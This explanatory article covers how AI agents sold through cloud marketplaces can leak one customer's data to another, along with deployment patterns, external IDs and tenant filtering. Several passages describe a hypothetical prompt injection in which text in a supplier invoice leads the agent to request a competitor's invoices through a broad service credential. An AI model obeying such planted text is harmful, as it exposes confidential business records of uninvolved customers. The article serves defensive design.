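# Data exposure between customers of AI agents sold through cloud marketplaces

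## How AI agents are sold through marketplaces, and what buyers end up sharing

Data exposure between customers is a failure in which software shared by many organisations reveals one organisation's data to another, or lets one change another's records. The risk is as old as business software that serves many companies at once, but it has become more pressing with AI agents. Companies now buy agents from the catalogues of cloud and business-software platforms and connect them to their mail, ledgers and customer records. They often share the running agent with every other company that bought it.

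An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan the steps of a task and then carries them out through other programs. *AI agent products*, the buyer documentation from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes agents as combining foundation models, which reason and plan, with tools for searching knowledge bases, calling other programs or updating records. *AWS Partner Guide to AI Agents and Tools in AWS Marketplace*, by Kurakundi and Ho, gives the example of a contact-centre agent that asks a customer questions, consults the company's internal documentation and then either resolves the problem or passes it to a person. Even this simple agent needs standing access to documents that outsiders are not supposed to see.

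### The marketplaces

A cloud marketplace is an online store attached to a cloud or business-software platform. The platform company lists the product, takes the order, bills the buyer, and then either installs the product or passes the buyer on to the seller. Microsoft (2026) offers to handle licensing, billing and deployment for developers, and to show their agents inside Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many office workers use throughout the day. For a small software company, this can replace much of a sales force.

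AWS opened its marketplace category for AI agents and agent tools on 16 July 2025 (AWS, 2025). Matt Yanchyshyn, the vice president who runs the marketplace, had expected 50 partners at launch and got 900. A year later he gave a figure of "over 3,400" in an interview published in SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds AI-assisted product listing service to its Marketplace portfolio* (2026). *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026) reports this as a count of listings, though Yanchyshyn had just been counting partners and may have meant those. Either way, the category has grown severalfold in a year.

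The other operators count differently, so their totals are hard to compare. Microsoft introduced its present marketplace in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). At its Ignite conference that November, it reported more than 4,000 AI apps and agents there, without separating agents from ordinary applications that include some AI. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, opened AgentExchange, a marketplace for agents, in March 2025. It has since merged this with its older app marketplace and the Slack marketplace, according to Salesforce's *What Is AgentExchange?*. The news site Techzine reported that the merged site had more than 10,000 Salesforce apps and more than 1,000 agents, subagents, tools and tool servers combined.

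ServiceNow makes software that runs internal workflows for large organisations. Douglas, its head of technology partnerships, describes its store as a marketplace for AI agents and thousands of applications, from both ServiceNow and its partners. In January 2026 the company reworked its partner programme to bring in more outside builders (ServiceNow, 2026). Google Cloud also sells other companies' agents. Todd (2026), in *Ping Identity launches trio of agents on Google Marketplace*, reported on three that perform identity administration from within Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Identity administration covers who may log in to what, so some agents now on sale do sensitive work.

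### One purchase, from listing to first request

AWS documents its purchase flow in enough detail to follow step by step. The flow begins with the seller, the company that built the agent. According to Clazar's *How to configure Fulfillment option in AI Agent Listing*, a help page for companies listing on AWS, the seller enters two web addresses, one for the landing page where AWS will send new buyers and one for the endpoint where the agent receives requests. The seller also chooses whether buyers prove who they are with API keys, which are secret strings that the seller issues, or with OAuth, a sign-in standard described below. Pricing can be an upfront contract, pay-as-you-go, or a mixture.

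Kurakundi and Ho describe the agents in this flow as "vendor-hosted": the seller runs them, and the buyer needs little more than a key. (AWS also lets sellers ship an agent as a container, a packaged program that the buyer runs in its own cloud account.)

When a buyer subscribes, AWS shows a confirmation page and then redirects the buyer's browser to the seller's landing page with a token, a string that represents the purchase. According to AWS's integration guide, the seller sends the token back to AWS through the ResolveCustomer operation and receives a customer ID. The seller then checks what the contract covers and listens for notices that the subscription has changed. Sellers also submit usage figures to AWS's metering service for billing.

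At this point AWS has a customer ID for the buyer, and the seller must create its own record of that customer, called a tenant, inside its service. *Building the AWS Marketplace SaaS Fulfillment Flow (ResolveCustomer and Beyond)* (2026), a developer's account of building this flow for four products, treats this as the seller's job once the token proves valid. AWS confirms the purchase but has no part in deciding what the tenant record will look like or how the seller's program will use it.

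Some products then give each buyer its own endpoint. The seller supplies an address template, such as AWS's example `{tenantId}.apps.example.com/mcp`. Once the buyer has registered on the seller's site, its identifier replaces the placeholder, so a company named Acme gets `acme-corp.apps.example.com/mcp`. The seller delivers the buyer's credentials to AWS Secrets Manager, a store for passwords and keys in the buyer's own account. The buyer can use the address directly or register it with AgentCore Gateway, an AWS service that connects a company's own agents to outside tools.

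AWS tells buyers that during registration the seller "provisions your dedicated environment". A buyer could easily read too much into this, because hundreds of personal web addresses can lead to the same running program and the same database. The address determines where a request goes but doesn't prove who sent it, so a seller that relied on the address alone would let callers choose whose data they get. A careful seller identifies the customer from the credential and rejects the request if the address names a different customer.

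AWS (2025) later made buying and connecting quicker. On 31 October 2025, it simplified the handling of OAuth credentials through Quick Launch, its guided set-up for new subscriptions, and let buyers attach remote tool servers from the marketplace directly to AgentCore Gateway. Neither change affects what the seller's program does with a request.

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* that since 30 November 2026 customers in the United States have been able to buy selected products with an email address and a credit card, without an AWS account. AI agents can now also make some purchases, which are charged to the customer's existing AWS bill. A buyer who uses the email option may have no cloud account. If the seller hosts the product, any separation between that buyer's data and other customers' data has to come from the seller.

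### A hypothetical invoice agent with 400 buyers

Suppose a small software company uses a cloud marketplace to sell an agent that processes invoices. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers send, matches each one to a purchase order in the buyer's accounting system, and schedules the payment. Through the marketplace, 400 companies have subscribed, including a furniture maker and its closest competitor.

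Four parties take part. The small software company is the seller, and the 400 subscribing companies are its buyers. The marketplace operator lists, reviews and bills for the agent. The model provider runs the language model that the agent calls, and most buyers never deal with it directly.

One company can play several of these roles. AWS operates a marketplace, rents out the machines many sellers run their agents on, and offers models through its Bedrock service. Salesforce operates AgentExchange and, as Albertson notes, also sells through the AWS marketplace, where business-software companies increasingly offer agents alongside their main products. Who must protect what therefore depends on the role a company plays in a given sale.

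In the hypothetical seller's service, each of the 400 buyers is a tenant, an entry with its own users, settings, invoices and connections. These tenants are defined only by the seller's program and database. Microsoft also uses "tenant" to mean a customer's own environment on its Azure cloud, and marketplace documents sometimes use the word in both senses.

The agent does its work through tool servers, which are programs that offer it functions to call, such as looking up a purchase order or scheduling a payment. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing functions to a model and carrying calls and results. The model writes the function's name and inputs, and the surrounding software sends the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The seller may run its own tool servers or rely on somebody else's.

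To reach a buyer's accounting system, the hypothetical agent needs an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a customer's behalf without a password. A finance manager at the furniture maker signs in to the accounting system once and approves the connection. The accounting system then issues a token to the seller, and the agent presents it whenever it needs the ledger. With 400 buyers connected, the seller holds at least 400 tokens. The accounting system can check that a token is valid and what it permits, but it generally cannot tell whether the agent is using the furniture maker's token while working for the furniture maker or for the competitor.

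Inside the seller's own cloud account, an agent's permissions come instead from its execution role, the cloud identity under which it runs. The role determines which databases the agent can read, which files it can open, and which stored keys it can fetch. If a single running copy of the hypothetical agent serves all 400 tenants, its role has to cover all their records unless the seller narrows the permission for each request.

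In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where a model will read them, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives its real instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An invoice, for example, could contain a sentence addressed to the model. Anyone who can send an invoice to one of the hypothetical agent's 400 buyers could try this, even if they are not a customer of the seller and do not know the seller exists.

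### The account boundary and the tenant boundary

Cloud platforms build much of their security around the account. When a program requests a file or database record, the platform checks the program's identity and normally denies the request if the data belongs to another account whose owner hasn't granted access. Model providers usually separate customers in a similar way, by tying each API key to one customer's account or organisation. This separation is called the account boundary. The platforms' engineers maintain it, and a very large number of customers rely on it.

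The hypothetical seller has one account with its cloud platform and one with its model provider, and the data of all 400 buyers passes through both. If the agent, while working for the furniture maker, queries the database for the competitor's invoices, the request comes from the seller's execution role and concerns the seller's database. Every check at the account boundary correctly passes, because the platform's customer is the seller, which is reading its own data. Similarly, the model provider receives the invoices of all 400 companies as traffic from a single client.

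A tenant boundary, which the seller has to build, should stop that request. Its purpose is tenant isolation, which means that no request made for one tenant can read or change another tenant's data. The cloud platform supplies useful parts, but the seller must decide which tenants' data each credential may reach (its entitlement) and enforce that decision wherever data is kept or passes through. In the hypothetical service, that means the database, the searchable index of past invoices, the agent's memory of earlier work, the logs, the store of OAuth tokens and the machines. A missing check in any one of these can expose a tenant's data even if the seller has secured the rest.

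Sellers of ordinary business software have had to keep customers' data separate for decades. They commonly label each record with the customer it belongs to and have their programs filter on that label, and a programmer can check the code for missing filters. Agents make that review harder because the model composes its requests while it runs, partly in response to text written by strangers, so nobody can list them all in advance. The filter therefore has to be somewhere the model cannot change it.

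A seller can avoid much of this problem by giving each buyer a separate copy of the service or by letting buyers run the agent themselves, though either option costs the seller or the buyer more. Buyers cannot tell from the purchase process which arrangement they have bought. The furniture maker would see the same subscription page, receive its credentials in the same way and send its invoices to the same kind of personal address whether it had the hypothetical agent to itself or shared it with 399 other buyers.

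## Where the agent runs: shared, dedicated or in the buyer's own account

How one buyer's data is kept separate from another's depends on whether buyers share an agent, get separate copies or run it themselves. In a shared copy, the seller's code provides most of the separation, while with separate copies the cloud platform's access controls can provide much of it.

In a pooled deployment, all tenants share one service. In a dedicated deployment, each tenant has a separate copy. AWS's *Agent deployment models* calls these "pool" and "silo", terms cloud engineers already used before AI agents. A mixed deployment combines the two, and in a buyer-hosted deployment the agent runs inside the buyer's own cloud account.

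### Pooled, dedicated and mixed deployments

In a pooled deployment, a single service would run the hypothetical invoice agent for both the furniture maker and its competitor, so it must identify which tenant each request belongs to. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*, a republished AWS blog post about a security-software company, describes one way to do this. A user signs in and receives a signed token containing the tenant's identifier, which the agent's code reads to decide where to send each tool call. The drawback, according to the post, is that separation between tenants relies entirely on application code. If that code mixed up the two companies' identifiers, the invoice agent would read the competitor's invoices with credentials that are valid for them.

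The seller can limit the damage by narrowing the credentials. In AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, a tool server receives the tenant's identity with each call and uses it to obtain temporary credentials for that tenant's data only. If the agent then queries another tenant's records, the query fails. The Axonius post describes a similar check in a gateway between the agent and its tools, but this design has many more parts to configure.

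Axonius itself chose dedicated deployment. It holds inventories of its customers' computer systems, which would be valuable to an intruder, and it already ran a private network for each customer. Each customer now also has its own agent, which connects to that customer's network and has no network path to anyone else's data. The cloud platform checks whether a caller may use a given customer's agent, so the agent's code does not have to sort requests by customer.

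Separate copies do not automatically have separate permissions, however. If the hypothetical seller ran 400 copies of its agent under one execution role that could read every database, customers' data would be hardly more isolated than before. In a reference design, Google Cloud avoids this by giving each tenant its own project, Google's basic container for resources and permissions, and by attaching a policy to each agent's identity that limits what the agent can reach. The tenants in that design are divisions of one company, but a seller could apply the same mechanism to outside customers.

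Dedicated agents may also share components. Google's design lets an agent call either a tool server inside its own project or a shared one. The shared server has to receive the end user's identity and check it on every call, which brings back much of the work that separate copies were supposed to remove. Axonius keeps documents for its agents in AWS's managed knowledge bases and isolates tenant-specific data with metadata filters, which select records by label. Even in this carefully divided service, some of the separation seems to depend on labels.

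A mixed deployment can divide the service by component or by customer. In AWS's example of dividing by component, every tenant has its own copy of the first agent but shares the second and third. In its example of dividing by customer, two tenants with strict compliance and performance needs have a complete set of agents to themselves, and the remaining tenants share a pool. A router sends each request to the right copy. The hypothetical seller might reserve dedicated copies for 20 buyers who pay extra, perhaps hospitals and banks, and keep the other 380 in a pool.

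A private connection protects a buyer's data only on its way to the agent, and the buyer may still share that agent with other customers. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes shared infrastructure for sellers whose tenants call from their own AWS accounts or require traffic to stay inside a private network.

### Control plane and application plane

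Even when each customer has a fully dedicated copy of the agent, the seller usually manages all the copies through one shared system. AWS's *Control plane vs. application plane*, an older paper that AWS keeps for historical reference, divides a service into an application plane and a control plane. The application plane does the work customers pay for. The seller uses the control plane to sign up and authenticate all tenants and to monitor and operate their environments.

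In the hypothetical service, the application plane would handle the invoices and payments. The control plane would record that the furniture maker is a customer and which copy of the agent serves it, report its usage for billing, and send out new versions of the agent.

AWS says that control-plane services contain no tenant isolation because they are global to all tenants. This is sensible, since an administrator checking which of 400 buyers have the latest version needs to see all of them. But it means that dedicated deployment separates buyers only in the application plane. An intruder who took over the control plane could perhaps change which copy serves which buyer, or send altered software to all 400 copies. The damage would depend on what those copies accept from the control plane.

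A seller can reduce this risk by sending the control plane as little data as possible. For example, the control plane needs the number of invoices the furniture maker processed this month (1,200), but not the invoices themselves. Support tools can remove this protection unnoticed if they let the seller's staff open any tenant's records from one administrative page.

### When the buyer runs the agent

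In a buyer-hosted deployment, customers do not share an application plane. The hypothetical agent would run in the furniture maker's cloud account, under an execution role that the furniture maker creates, and read invoices from storage there. The competitor would run a separate installation in its own account, so the account boundary would separate the two installations.

Data may still return to the seller. AWS allows the application plane to run in the seller's account, the buyer's account or both. If the product counts as software as a service (software the seller operates for its customers), the control plane must stay in infrastructure the seller manages. A product set up this way will normally keep some connection to the seller, if only to report usage or fetch updates.

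The data sent over that connection varies by product. Aurva documents a monitoring product whose data plane, the part that handles the customer's data, runs inside the customer's account and collects queries to the customer's databases. It forwards them to a control plane, which processes them and produces reports. A buyer of such a product would need to ask where the control plane runs, because database queries can contain names, account numbers and other sensitive values.

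The hypothetical invoice agent could send data out of the furniture maker's account in two ways. It might upload error logs that include the text of the invoice that caused the error. It might also call the language model through the seller's account with the model provider, which would send out every invoice the agent reads. To control the model calls itself, the furniture maker would need its own account with the provider and an agent that can use that account.

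Buyer hosting also places the seller's code in the buyer's account, rather than the buyer's data in the seller's. The code can do whatever its execution role permits, and buyers often permit too much. Datadog (2024), a cloud-monitoring company, examined thousands of organisations and found that 10% of third-party integrations had permissions that let the vendor read all the data in an account or take over the whole account. That figure covers all kinds of integrations, but buyers setting up an agent face the same temptation to grant broad access to get it working. With that access, a compromised installation of the invoice agent could reach the furniture maker's payroll and designs, which a seller-hosted agent might never have been able to access.

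Running the agent in the buyer's account also exposes the seller's work, because the account's administrators can generally open the agent's package and read its prompts and much of its code. The hypothetical seller would be giving its instructions for spotting duplicate invoices to 400 companies, some of which might prefer to build their own agent. Putting the same secret key for the control plane in every package would be a worse mistake. Any buyer could extract the key and, if the control plane checked nothing else, pose as another buyer, which would recreate in the control plane the exposure between customers that buyer hosting was meant to remove.

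### The four patterns compared

The table applies the patterns to the hypothetical invoice agent. Its last row covers only the machines that run the agent.

| | Pooled | Dedicated | Mixed | Buyer-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Seller's account, in one store with tenant labels | Seller's infrastructure, in one store per buyer | Separate stores for 20 buyers, one store for 380 | Buyer's account, plus anything the agent sends back |
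| Model calls | Through the seller's account with the model provider | Through the seller's account | Through the seller's account | Through the buyer's or the seller's account, depending on the product |
| Credentials for buyers' systems | Seller holds all 400 sets together | Seller can keep each set with its own copy | Seller keeps 20 sets apart and 380 together | Buyer can keep them in its own account |
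| Logs | Seller's account, all buyers together | Seller's infrastructure, separable by copy | Both arrangements | Buyer's account, with possible copies to the seller |
| Who patches | Seller, once | Seller, across 400 copies | Seller, across the pool and 20 copies | Seller issues the update, and the buyer often has to install it |
| Reach of one compromised copy | Up to 400 buyers | One buyer, if permissions are narrow | Up to 380 buyers, or one | One buyer, possibly including unrelated systems |
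| Reach of a compromised control plane | Up to 400 buyers | Up to 400 buyers | Up to 400 buyers | Every installation that accepts its commands |
| Monthly computing cost | About $355 | About $14,200 if always on | About $1,070 | About $36 on each buyer's bill |

AWS's *Amazon ECS Pricing* lists container rates in Northern Virginia of $0.000011244 per second for one virtual processor and $0.000001235 per second for one gigabyte of memory. If each copy of the hypothetical agent needs one processor and two gigabytes, running one copy continuously for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, costs $35.55. Giving each of the 400 buyers their own copy costs $14,219 a month. If a shared pool of ten copies can handle all the buyers' invoices, the monthly bill is $355, or 89 cents per buyer.

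This calculation makes dedicated deployment look about as expensive as it can, because always-on copies spend most of their time waiting. Newer services charge only for use. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* sets no minimum fee for an AWS service that runs each agent session in its own small virtual machine. In AWS's example, a ten-minute customer-support session that spends 90% of its time waiting costs $0.0067. If each of the 400 buyers sent 1,000 invoices a month and each invoice needed a session like that one, the total would be $2,681 a month. One shared agent would cost almost the same as 400 separate ones, because the number of sessions would not change.

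Neither calculation includes databases, staff or calls to the language model. Those calls account for most of an agent's running cost, according to the Axonius post. They cost roughly the same in every pattern, so the extra machines for dedicated copies raise the total bill by a smaller percentage than the table suggests.

A change in billing does not remove the work of managing hundreds of copies. The Axonius post lists slower sign-up, the work of monitoring and updating each copy, and a default limit of 1,000 agents per AWS account, which AWS can raise. The hypothetical seller would fit within that limit but would need automation to create, update and delete copies.

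### Entering the buyer's account

Sellers often need access to a buyer's cloud account even when they run the agent themselves. Suppose the furniture maker keeps its invoices in its own AWS account, and the seller's pooled agent has to read them. The furniture maker could give the seller a permanent key, but the seller would then have to store it safely, along with 399 others. AWS recommends using a role instead, which is a set of permissions that an approved outsider can take on, or "assume", for a limited time.

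AWS sets out the procedure, and for the invoice agent it would run as follows:

1. The seller generates an identifier for the furniture maker that no other customer has, called an external ID, and supplies it together with the seller's AWS account number.
2. The furniture maker creates a role in its own account. The role's trust policy admits only callers from the seller's account who present that external ID, and its permission policy allows them to read the invoice folder.
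3. The furniture maker enters the role's full name on the seller's settings page.
4. When the agent needs an invoice, the seller's program sends AWS the role name and the external ID. AWS checks both conditions and returns temporary credentials.

The external ID is there to stop another customer from misusing the third step. Role names are not secret, and people can sometimes guess them or find them in documentation. Suppose the competitor, which is also a customer, enters the furniture maker's role name on its own settings page. Without an external ID, the seller's program would ask AWS for that role, and AWS would grant it because the request came from an account that the furniture maker trusts. The agent would then load the furniture maker's invoices into the competitor's tenant. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses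 it for the wrong person.

With the external ID, the same attempt fails. Because the request comes from the competitor, the seller's program attaches the competitor's ID. The furniture maker's role requires a different ID, so AWS refuses access. Dileepan and McDowell explain in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others* that this works only if the seller generates the ID and customers cannot change it. A customer who could choose the ID could enter another customer's ID along with that customer's role name. Two customers with the same ID would also have no protection from each other.

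The buyer can also leave the condition out of the role by mistake. Dileepan and McDowell therefore tell sellers to try assuming each new role without an external ID. If AWS grants the request, the seller should reject the set-up and ask the buyer to correct it.

The security firm Praetorian tested 90 vendors for *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, an undated survey whose examples come from 2018 and 2019. It found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% showed customers an ID that they could not edit on the page, but the vendor's server accepted a changed value. Where testers could alter an ID, they opened a second customer account to check that no other safeguard stopped the attack.

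Datadog's 2024 figures look much better, with only 2% of third-party roles failing to require an external ID, but Datadog looked at the roles that buyers had created, while Praetorian looked at how sellers handled the IDs. A role can require an ID and still offer no protection if the seller lets customers choose which ID to send. Sellers may also have improved since Praetorian's tests, but a buyer cannot tell by inspecting its own role.

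AWS does not treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can see it. Praetorian, however, advises sellers to guard it like a private key. AWS's position holds as long as only the seller's program chooses the ID sent with each request, because knowing another customer's ID is then useless. Praetorian's survey shows how often that assumption failed, so keeping IDs out of logs and web pages seems an easy second line of defence.

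An external ID does not stop an intruder who controls the seller's systems, since the seller can legitimately assume every buyer's role. Praetorian notes that the seller's AWS activity logs may contain all the role names and IDs. Datadog Security Labs points out that leaked temporary credentials last at most 12 hours, a clear improvement on permanent keys, but an intruder who remains inside the seller's account can request new ones. The furniture maker's remaining protection is the permission policy from the second step, which should allow access only to the invoice folder.

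### How strong is the case for pooling?

AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* lists fully separate infrastructure for every tenant as a common mistake, because many tenants would do well on shared resources. It recommends a pooled standard tier, dedicated resources for premium customers and, optionally, complete isolation for the largest. The guidance concerns performance more than confidentiality, but the savings from pooling also matter for security, because a small seller that spends $14,000 a month on idle machines has less to spend on people who review its code.

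Fast patching may be the better argument for a pooled service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the median cloud service had 4 known high or critical vulnerabilities in outside software libraries in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the rise to AI models that are good at finding such flaws, and attackers have access to these models too. The hypothetical seller can fix a pooled service for all 400 buyers in one release. With dedicated copies, it has to confirm 400 updates. With buyer-hosted copies, it may have to wait for 400 companies to act, and some will probably still be running the flawed version months later.

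Uniform configuration helps for similar reasons. A pool has one set of permissions to review and one set of logs to watch. Separate copies tend to diverge as customers ask for exceptions, such as a different model, an extra tool or a temporary permission that nobody removes. Testing one copy then reveals little about the other 399.

These advantages depend on the seller making good changes. A pooled service delivers a faulty or malicious update to every buyer at once. Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running library versions less than a day old, and it recommends waiting before adopting new releases because the community usually catches hijacked libraries within hours. With dedicated copies, the seller could try an update on a few buyers before giving it to the rest. A pooled service can also release in stages, but its tenants still share the database and any credentials that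 give access to it.

The more basic objection is that pooling is safe only if the seller's code is right every time. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment*, another republished AWS post, says that separate resources can rely on coarse rules, such as one that keeps an agent out of another tenant's database, while shared tables need fine-grained rules that distinguish one row from the next. Fine-grained rules are easier to get wrong, and an error in a pool can expose all 400 buyers.

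Buyers also can't easily check what happens to their data. In Computer Weekly, Donato Capitella and Nick Jones of the security consultancy Reversec write that when vendors run software for their customers, risk concentrates in a few large providers and customers see less of what happens to their data, which makes it harder for them to detect an incident. A dedicated copy in the seller's account doesn't give the buyer much more visibility unless the seller shares the logs. Running the agent in the buyer's own account does give more visibility, provided the buyer has people to read the logs.

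If the hypothetical seller can maintain 400 copies as reliably as one, usage-based pricing removes most of the financial argument for pooling, and dedicated copies with narrow permissions would contain a mistake much better than a pool would. Otherwise, a well-maintained pool with separate temporary credentials for each tenant is probably safer than hundreds of neglected installations. A few buyers with unusually sensitive records could still pay for their own copies.

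## When the agent chooses whose data to request

Software that serves many customers usually keeps their data separate by checking each request. The request names a customer, or tenant, and the server confirms that the caller's credential covers that tenant before returning any data. In the hypothetical invoice service, the agent would call a tool with the furniture maker's identifier, and the tool server would check whether the credential covers the furniture maker's records.

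This check assumes that the caller has named the right tenant. That is reasonable for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the code that fills in the identifier, and an outsider would have to alter that code or steal a credential to change the identifier. In an AI agent, a language model writes the whole call, including the identifier. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP's security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), contrasts MCP, where the model decides which requests to make while it runs, with older web interfaces, where developers decide in advance.

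A supplier's invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent to fetch the competitor's recent invoices for comparison. If the model follows this instruction, it calls the usual tool with the competitor's identifier. The seller's service account, the identity the agent uses for its tool calls, covers all 400 tenants. The access check therefore passes, and the server returns the competitor's invoices even though every component has worked as its programmers intended.

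### The confused deputy

This is a form of the confused deputy problem. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the operating system let it write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

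The compiler had permission to change the billing file, which the customer had no right to change. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

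Hardy preferred a different remedy, the capability, which is a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. *AGENTCAP* (2026) and *DelegateGuard* (2026) apply capabilities to AI agents. The external ID, the remedy in AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, also ties authority to a particular customer, and the program that attaches it does not follow instructions in invoices.

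*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that, with agents, the person who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate. This separation can produce a confused deputy, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines as a case where the user lacks permission for a resource but the agent has it. In its example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures with its own permissions.

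A server can prevent an agent from retrieving data that its user isn't allowed to see by checking the user's permissions instead of the agent's. This doesn't help if the user's own credential also covers data that the agent shouldn't access.

### The stochastic deputy

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, examine this harder case. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the hotel-management system they studied. They call an agent a stochastic deputy when three conditions hold:

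1. It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
2. Its selection comes from a process that does not guarantee a correct answer, so the same input can lead to different selections.
3. It receives instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the person it works for.

Teaching the agent to check whose authority it is using would not solve the problem because of the third condition, which is the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Because of the second condition, testing cannot certify the agent, since a run of successful trials can only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail and cannot show that it never will.

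The paper expresses the possible damage as a formula:

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for every tenant *t* in E(*p*)

Here *p* is the user or account the agent acts for, E(*p*) is the entitlement of *p*, and Rows(*t*) is the data of tenant *t*. The symbol ⋃ means the union of the sets. An attacker who controls the model's choices can therefore reach the data of every tenant the credential covers, whichever tenant the agent is working for.

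Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses one login to manage 12 of the hypothetical agent's 400 buyers, and each buyer receives 1,000 invoices a month. While the agent works on one client's invoices, a successful injection could reach all 12,000 belonging to the firm's clients. If the agent uses the seller's service account instead of the firm's login, the injection could reach all 400,000.

A finance manager at the furniture maker has a login that covers only that company, so the formula contains a single tenant and a call naming the competitor fails. The problem arises only where a credential spans several tenants, as it may for resellers, managed-service firms that run software for client companies, and a seller's own service account. Baig and colleagues report that most accounts in the hotel system had small entitlements, but companies operating several hotels had much larger ones.

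The finance manager's narrow login helps only if it applies to the whole request. Many services check the user's login when the request arrives, then do everything else through one powerful account. Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* contrasts this with passing the user's own identity through to the database.

### Taking the tenant out of the call

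Baig and colleagues propose removing the tenant's name from everything the model can write. For the hypothetical invoice agent, the same call would change as follows:

```
Before: get_invoices(tenant_id="furniture-maker", status="unpaid", limit=50)
After:  get_invoices(status="unpaid", limit=50)
```

In the first version, the model could write the competitor's identifier where the furniture maker's should be. The second version has no place for an identifier, and the server rejects a call that adds one. To determine whose invoices to return, the server reads the tenant from a signed token that the sign-in service issued when the user logged in. The program around the model attaches the token to the call. Changing the token without the sign-in service's private key invalidates the signature.

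Developers can get part of this ready-made. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* documents "authenticated parameters", which a developer ties to fields in the login token so that the software fills in the tenant's identifier for each call.

During development, Baig and colleagues found that their program accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic or Devanagari, when reading the token, so permission groups that looked different to an administrator could have given access to the same tenant. They also decided to refuse malformed permissions instead of skipping them, because skipping one could silently remove a user's access to a hotel. The user would report this as an ordinary fault, and nobody would investigate it as a security problem.

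A signed token can still grant access to too much data. The paper's formal goal is that a session never reads outside its credential's entitlement, but the hypothetical bookkeeping firm's entitlement would still include all 12 clients. For such accounts, the paper suggests a separate tool that lists the permitted tenants and lets the caller select one. If the model makes that selection, injected text can influence it and most of the original problem returns. It would be safer for the bookkeeper to choose a client on screen before the agent starts, and for the sign-in service to issue a token for that client alone. The seller's service account should be narrowed in a similar way, because a token for all 400 tenants is dangerous even if it is properly signed.

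AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes an agent for medical clinics that follows much of this approach. The user's login token contains the clinic's identifier, and a tool uses that identifier to obtain temporary credentials for that clinic only. But the tool reads the identifier from a separate header, which the agent's code sets. A gateway verifies the token, and the tool then trusts the header because it arrived with an authenticated request. The post describes no step that checks the header against the token. Text in a medical record cannot normally change the header, because the model does not write it, but a programming error or an agent that can run its own commands could. Taking the identifier directly from the verified token would prevent both problems.

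### Filtering in the database

After the server identifies the right tenant, it still has to filter every query by that tenant. Baig and colleagues' server has several dozen tools, and if a programmer forgets the filter in one of them, the query returns every tenant's records without raising an error.

Row-level security moves the filter into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as one that limits a session to rows labelled with its own tenant, and the database applies the rule to every query on that table. *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), from Cockroach Labs, which sells a database with this feature, notes that a forgotten filter or a query written on the fly then cannot leak another tenant's rows. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes how to pass the signed-in user's identity into the database session. The row filter can then use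 that identity, and the audit log can link each query to a person.

PostgreSQL and SQL Server have row-level security built in, but MySQL, which the hotel system uses, does not. As a substitute, Baig and colleagues generated views, which are saved queries that programs can use like tables, and put the tenant filter inside them. The application has permission to read the views but not the underlying tables, so a query sent directly to the tables fails. They tested this on a local copy of the database and have not installed it in the live system.

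The live system instead sends all queries through a single application module, which adds the filter and rejects any query written as plain text. A programmer who forgets the filter now gets an error. But the application's database account can still read every row, so any code that opened its own connection could read every tenant's data. An automated inspection of the server's code found no tool that did this. Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a restaurant-software analytics system that also separates tenants in code outside the model, and combines this with signed requests and a check on the meaning of each query.

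Filters can fail when a query combines two tables. Suppose the agent retrieves the furniture maker's invoices and looks up each supplier's details in a second table. A filter on the invoices does not restrict the supplier table, so if the furniture maker and its competitor buy timber from the same mill, the mill's entry might include terms it negotiated with the competitor.

The hotel system had this problem with returning guests, because a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another hotel had created. About two-fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary in at least one row. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows crossed one, and every crossing record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Their query builder now adds the tenant condition to each joined table as well as the first.

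Finally, all results pass through one function that removes personal details the agent does not need. It masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. In a sample of 500 records, no usable part of a telephone number or email address got through. Guests' names stay visible because receptionists need them. The function recognises personal data by column name, so it could miss a telephone number in a column called "remarks".

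### What the filter costs

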